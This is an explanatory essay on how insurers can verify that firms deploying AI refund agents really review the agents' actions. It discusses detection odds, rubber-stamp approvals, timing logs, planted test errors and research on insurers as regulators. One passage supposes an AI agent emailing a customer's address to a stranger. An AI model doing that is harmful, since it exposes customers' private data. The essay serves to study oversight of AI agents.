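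Losing the whole policy was much harsher than losing one claim for breaking an autonomy limit would be, and it came too late to prevent the attack. Travelers had some warning, because the firm had disclosed an earlier ransomware attack in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. The firm said it had since improved its security, and Travelers seems to have taken its word until the second attack. The prospect of losing a whole policy may make other firms answer insurers' questions more carefully. But if an agent has harmed outsiders, rescission may leave their claims to a small firm that can't afford to pay them.

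A false statement about human review would be harder to prove than one about whether a server asked for a second proof of identity, which an investigator can establish. If the retailer says that an employee approves every refund above $100, and the logs show that an employee clicked "approve" each time, the statement is literally true even if nobody read the orders.

### How often the insurer must catch a skipped check

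With half of each $8,000 hotel refund insured, the retailer saved 50 cents per refund by dropping its $2 check, and the fair surcharge for doing so was $1.50. Suppose the retailer tells its insurer that staff check every hotel refund, and pays the surcharge only for the skipped checks that the insurer catches. The insurer must catch at least one in three to keep the retailer from profiting by cheating. If it catches one in four, the surcharge averages about 38 cents per skipped check, which is less than the 50 cents the retailer saves.

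In the notation of the review formula, if *d* is the chance of detection and *F* is the charge for each skipped check that the insurer discovers, honest checking pays only if

*d* × *F* > *c* − (1 − *s*) × *q* × *p* × *L*

The right-hand side is what the retailer saves by skipping the check, which is larger for firms whose checks cost more. If a check costs $2.80, skipping it saves $1.30, so with a $1.50 charge the insurer would have to catch about 87% of skipped checks. For firms to make every worthwhile check (any that costs less than $3), the insurer must either catch every skipped check or charge more than the fair surcharge.

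| Chance that the insurer catches a skipped check | Charge needed to preserve a $2 check | Charge needed to preserve every worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| One in three | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| 10% | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| 5% | $10.00 | $30.00 |

High charges let the insurer audit less often, but they also make its mistakes more expensive for retailers. If a fault in the logs makes 200 checked refunds look unchecked, a careful retailer would be billed $300 at the fair rate and $6,000 at the highest rate in the table.

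The insurer could instead wait for a claim, find out whether anyone checked that refund, and refuse to pay if nobody did. Dropping the check would still save the retailer 50 cents per refund, but the retailer could lose the insurer's payments, which average $2 per unchecked refund. Refusing one such claim in four is enough to remove the gain. Waiting for claims is also much cheaper than auditing, because only one unchecked refund in 2,000 leads to a claim.

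Its weakness is that the retailer may go years without learning that the insurer will enforce the limits. If the retailer handles 200 hotel refunds a year and checks none, it should expect one bad refund every ten years. Its managers can learn this sooner from random audits, so an insurer might audit a few customers each year and investigate every large claim.

### Review that exists only on paper

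Suppose the retailer's reviewers earn $30 an hour, so a $2 check takes four minutes. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after 12 seconds costs the retailer 10 cents. If she catches nothing and the insurer still counts her click as a check, the retailer's average costs are as follows.

| What the retailer does with an $8,000 refund | Cost of check | Retailer's share of losses | Premium | Retailer's total |
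|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks it carefully | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Admits that nobody checks it | none | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Clicks "approve" without reading | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.60 |

The surcharge stops the retailer from openly dropping the check, but makes a worthless check the cheapest choice. If the retailer chooses that, the insurer receives 50 cents for cover that costs it $2. This can happen without the retailer's managers intending it. Reviewing 300 approvals a day carefully would take 20 hours, so a reviewer asked to do that many will probably click through them quickly.

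Published evidence that people approve AI agents' actions out of habit is mostly indirect. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its requests, but the approval rate doesn't measure how closely they looked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It borrows the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise well, from management research. It says the right number depends on the task and gives no estimate for AI agents.

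The insurer can at least work out whether the claimed review is possible. The retailer's staff originally reviewed 280 refunds a week, which would take one person just under 19 hours at four minutes each. If the number of refunds triples, the same rules require 56 hours of review a week. A retailer that still has one reviewer and reports no missed checks has probably reduced the time she spends on each.

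### Testing whether reviewers are looking

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask for *override rates*, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change. These rates are useful when the agent makes many mistakes. Suppose tests on past orders show that an agent gets one refund in 20 wrong. Its reviewers are said to catch three quarters of these errors, but they have just approved 200 refunds in a row. If they were checking that well, the chance of their approving all 200 would be less than one in 1,000.

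When an agent is accurate, an insurer can learn very little from override rates about whether reviewers check its work. Careful reviewers would approve 99.96% of the hotel refunds, and reviewers who never read them would approve 100%. The retailer handles far too few refunds for the insurer to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse, because staff could meet it by rejecting good refunds.

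The time between opening a refund and approving it is more informative. If the retailer's rules say that a reviewer must read the customer's message and compare the order with the bank details, a reviewer who approves after three seconds hasn't followed them. Experienced reviewers will legitimately work faster than new ones, and any reviewer can leave a window open while doing something else, so the log should also record whether the reviewer opened the order history. A sudden change is worth investigating even if nobody knows how long a review should take. If the typical approval time falls from three minutes to 20 seconds in the month after cover begins, the insurer should ask why.

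The most direct test is to plant errors. An auditor adds ten wrong refunds to the approval queue over several weeks, set up so that no money leaves if someone approves them. Staff who catch three errors in four will find at least five of the ten about 98% of the time, compared with about 8% for staff who catch one in four. The insurer can then reasonably estimate *q*, the share of errors that review catches, without waiting decades for the retailer's real mistakes to accumulate.

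The insurer can also base its premium on the result. If the reviewer who only clicks found none of the planted errors, the retailer would pay the $2 premium for unchecked refunds. Its total cost would rise from $2.60 to $4.10, making careful checking its cheapest choice again.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewers could learn to recognize them. Someone outside the reviewers' department also has to choose the timing, because a manager who knew it could warn her staff. Even a well-designed test measures only how well staff catch the kinds of mistakes the auditor thought of, so a team that finds every wrong bank account might still miss a new type of fraud.

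### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

Car insurance provides good evidence that monitoring makes insured people more careful. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could choose to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. It tracked how far, how fast and how late at night they drove, and how hard they braked. They got a small discount for taking part and could earn another at renewal if they drove well.

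Jin and Vasserman tested whether monitoring changed people's driving by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after the monitored period, then subtracting any change among unmonitored drivers. Drivers made 23% fewer claims while monitored than afterward. The device was active for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have reduced claims by about 30%.

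Safer drivers were also more likely to agree to monitoring. In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 people than similar unmonitored drivers. Roughly nine of those 14, or 64%, came from changes in how monitored drivers drove, and the other five came from this selection. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to monitoring would overstate its effect on behavior by more than half.

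Drivers' claims rose once the monitoring stopped, so an insurer that examines an AI deployer's logs for only three months should not expect the benefit to last. The driving data remained useful for pricing, however. Over the next six months, the drivers with the best scores had about 60% lower risk than unmonitored drivers, while those with the worst had about 40% higher risk. Logs could similarly help an insurer identify careless deployers, even if monitoring did not make them more careful.

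Only about 10% to 20% of drivers completed the program. Jin and Vasserman caution that those who declined may have been less able to become safer drivers, so the average driver would probably improve by less than 30%. They estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored about as much as losing $93. A retailer may object more strongly, because its logs contain customers' messages and details of its business. A discount for sharing logs will probably attract the firms with the least to hide.

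The results may also overstate what monitoring would do for AI deployers, because the drivers who were monitored also received the discount. At the retailer, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each refund may get none of the insurance savings. The device also recorded behavior that is difficult to fake, since a driver can avoid harsh braking only by braking gently. It is much easier for a reviewer to fill a log with approvals without checking the refunds.

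### The argument over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how far insurers will do this kind of checking. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare an insurer to a regulator, because both must work out how much harm an activity might do and which precautions are worthwhile. Trout summarizes their reasons for thinking insurers want to prevent losses. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims. It can also charge less than its rivals if its customers are safer, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice that comes with it.

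Fire insurers have successfully promoted safety standards. According to CSIS, American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, which still drafts model safety codes. Insurers grade each community and set premiums there based on the grade, which encourages local governments to enforce the codes.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout explains their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may not get its money back, because a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium. If one insurer spends $2,000 teaching the retailer's staff to catch fraudulent refunds, a rival that spent nothing can undercut it at the next renewal. Jin and Vasserman find a similar problem in their model of the car insurance market. The insurer would offer drivers less for their monitoring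 data, and collect less of it, if the law made it share the data with competitors.

These arguments are compatible. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain why an insurer benefits when its customers have fewer accidents, and Abraham and Schwarcz explain why preventing those accidents may still be unprofitable for the insurer. Which matters more should depend on the market.

Trout cites John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) for a prominent example of insurers acting successfully as regulators. But he says Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) shows that directors' and officers' insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

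Ownership may explain some of the difference. Trout notes that nearly all the prominent successes involve *mutuals*, insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for each other's carelessness, so they have a reason to accept inspections and to press careless members to improve. But police departments and company boards differ in many other ways. Insuring a public body evidently doesn't guarantee good oversight, since Trout also cites a study of school districts' insurance against civil rights claims as an example of failure.

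The insurers now selling AI cover look more like the directors' insurers in their ownership. Munich Re and Cowbell, for example, are not owned by the firms they insure. A mutual owned by online retailers might enforce limits on refund agents more strictly, because every member would pay for the others' bad refunds.

Trout and colleagues compared cyber insurers by *loss ratio*, the share of premiums spent paying claims and defending against them. The gap between the best-performing quarter of the market and the worst grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They infer that choosing customers carefully and requiring security controls helped the best insurers. But ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap, and luck alone could widen it in a bad year.

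They also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. The difference is encouraging, but cyber insurers turn away firms with weak security, so their customers might have done better even without the insurers' help.

### When a liability insurer would rather not know

A liability insurer can save money by reducing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Trout calls the second the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He cites research showing that employment insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them improve the workplace. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches.

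Records of human review could create the same temptation. If a customer sues the retailer because its agent sent her address to a stranger, a log showing that staff approved the email in two seconds would help her case. A liability insurer might advise the retailer to keep fewer records or to avoid testing its reviewers. An insurer that covers the retailer's own financial losses has less reason to discourage good logs, because nobody has to prove fault before it pays.

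Trout thinks clearer and stricter liability would help, because an insurer gains less from hiding evidence of carelessness if its customer has to pay whether or not it was careless. Where liability depends on negligence, he expects insurers to bring customers up to the industry's usual standard but to have less interest in raising that standard. For example, if most retailers approve refunds after only a glance, an insurer may not require a closer check.

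### Whether the conditions for enforcement hold for deployers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets out conditions under which insurers are likely to reduce harm. He applies them mainly to the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and favors requiring those companies to insure against catastrophes. He expects much less from a broad requirement that also covers the firms that use AI, because it would spread insurance over many different policyholders and many small losses, which insurers would do little to prevent.

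The size of the policy is one reason. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Standalone AI policies cover at most about $50 million, and the retailer would need far less. An insurer may send a specialist to visit a large company, but will more likely send a small one a standard form.

Insurers also have less reason to enforce limits on deployers when the losses are small and frequent. Trout cites research on environmental insurance suggesting that cover for small, frequent pollution either increases harm or reduces it only slightly, while cover for catastrophic pollution reduces it. An insurer can absorb frequent bad refunds and raise its prices later, but a single catastrophe could threaten its survival.

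Competition may make insurers even less strict while the market is new. Trout says that insurers often enter new markets with small policies and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They may also charge too little, to win customers and gather data sooner. When competition for insurance business in general is strong, insurers may also be reluctant to impose strict conditions.

Some conditions do favor enforcement by insurers. Deployers are businesses that can keep records, which makes them easier to monitor than consumers. Several sellers of AI cover are also specialists, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses effectively. Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, and regularly inspects the plants it insures. Unlike an insurer of refund agents, it also has a monopoly on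 some cover that the law requires, so it needn't worry that a competitor will benefit from its work.

### What checking does to the price

Suppose the retailer handles 200 hotel refunds a year, and the insurer spends $300 a year examining the logs and planting errors. The table compares three policies that each pay half of every loss. It leaves out the insurers' profits and other expenses.

| Policy | Retailer's checks | Retailer's share of losses | Premium | Retailer's yearly total |
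|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer monitors, and staff check | $400 | $100 | $400 | $900 |
| No monitoring, priced for no checks | none | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| No monitoring, priced as though staff check | none | $400 | $100 | $500 |

Even if both insurers charge a fair price, the retailer does better without monitoring. Careful checks would save it $1 per refund after wages, or $200 a year, but monitoring them would cost $300. The two policies would cost the same at 300 refunds a year, and a retailer with 2,000 would save $1,700 by choosing the monitored one. Enforcement is therefore much more likely to make sense for large deployers, or where an insurer can get reliable logs for a few dollars.

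The third policy attracts retailers of any size because its insurer believes their answers to the questionnaire. The insurer loses $300 a year on each customer like this one, but may not notice for some time. With ten such customers, it should expect one bad refund a year instead of one every four years, and could easily blame the difference on bad luck. With a hundred, it would expect ten a year instead of two or three, and would soon realize that something was wrong. Until then, careful insurers would struggle to compete with it.

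CSIS considers the most fundamental problem in insuring AI to be that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them, or whether the controls customers claim to have exist. It recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify these controls against standards that an auditor can test. A retailer could then pay for one assessment and show it to every insurer. Insurers that don't check controls would lose some of their advantage, but someone other than a single insurer would have to pay to develop the tests.

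Some insurers already run checks before they sell a policy. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a firm governs its AI and make the answers a condition of cover. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Both checks come at the start of a policy, when a customer most wants to look careful.

### Underwriters' confidence in their customers

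An underwriter who thinks her customers already manage AI well has little reason to spend money checking. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between these results. The gap suggests that underwriters may overrate their customers, but "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and firms may manage AI in general better than they manage agents. Firms that buy insurance at Lloyd's may also be better run than average.

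The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in that market, found similar confidence when it asked them about an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle. In 64% of responses, underwriters judged that customers' own testing usually kept the risk acceptably low. In another 9%, they thought it did enough to make a severe loss less likely, and in 27% they considered it inadequate. These are opinions about how well customers manage the risk, and they may be of little use in judging a retailer's approval queue.

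An insurer could cheaply test whether its underwriters are overconfident. For each of 20 customers, it could ask them to predict how many of ten planted errors the customer's reviewers would catch, then plant the errors and compare the results with the predictions.
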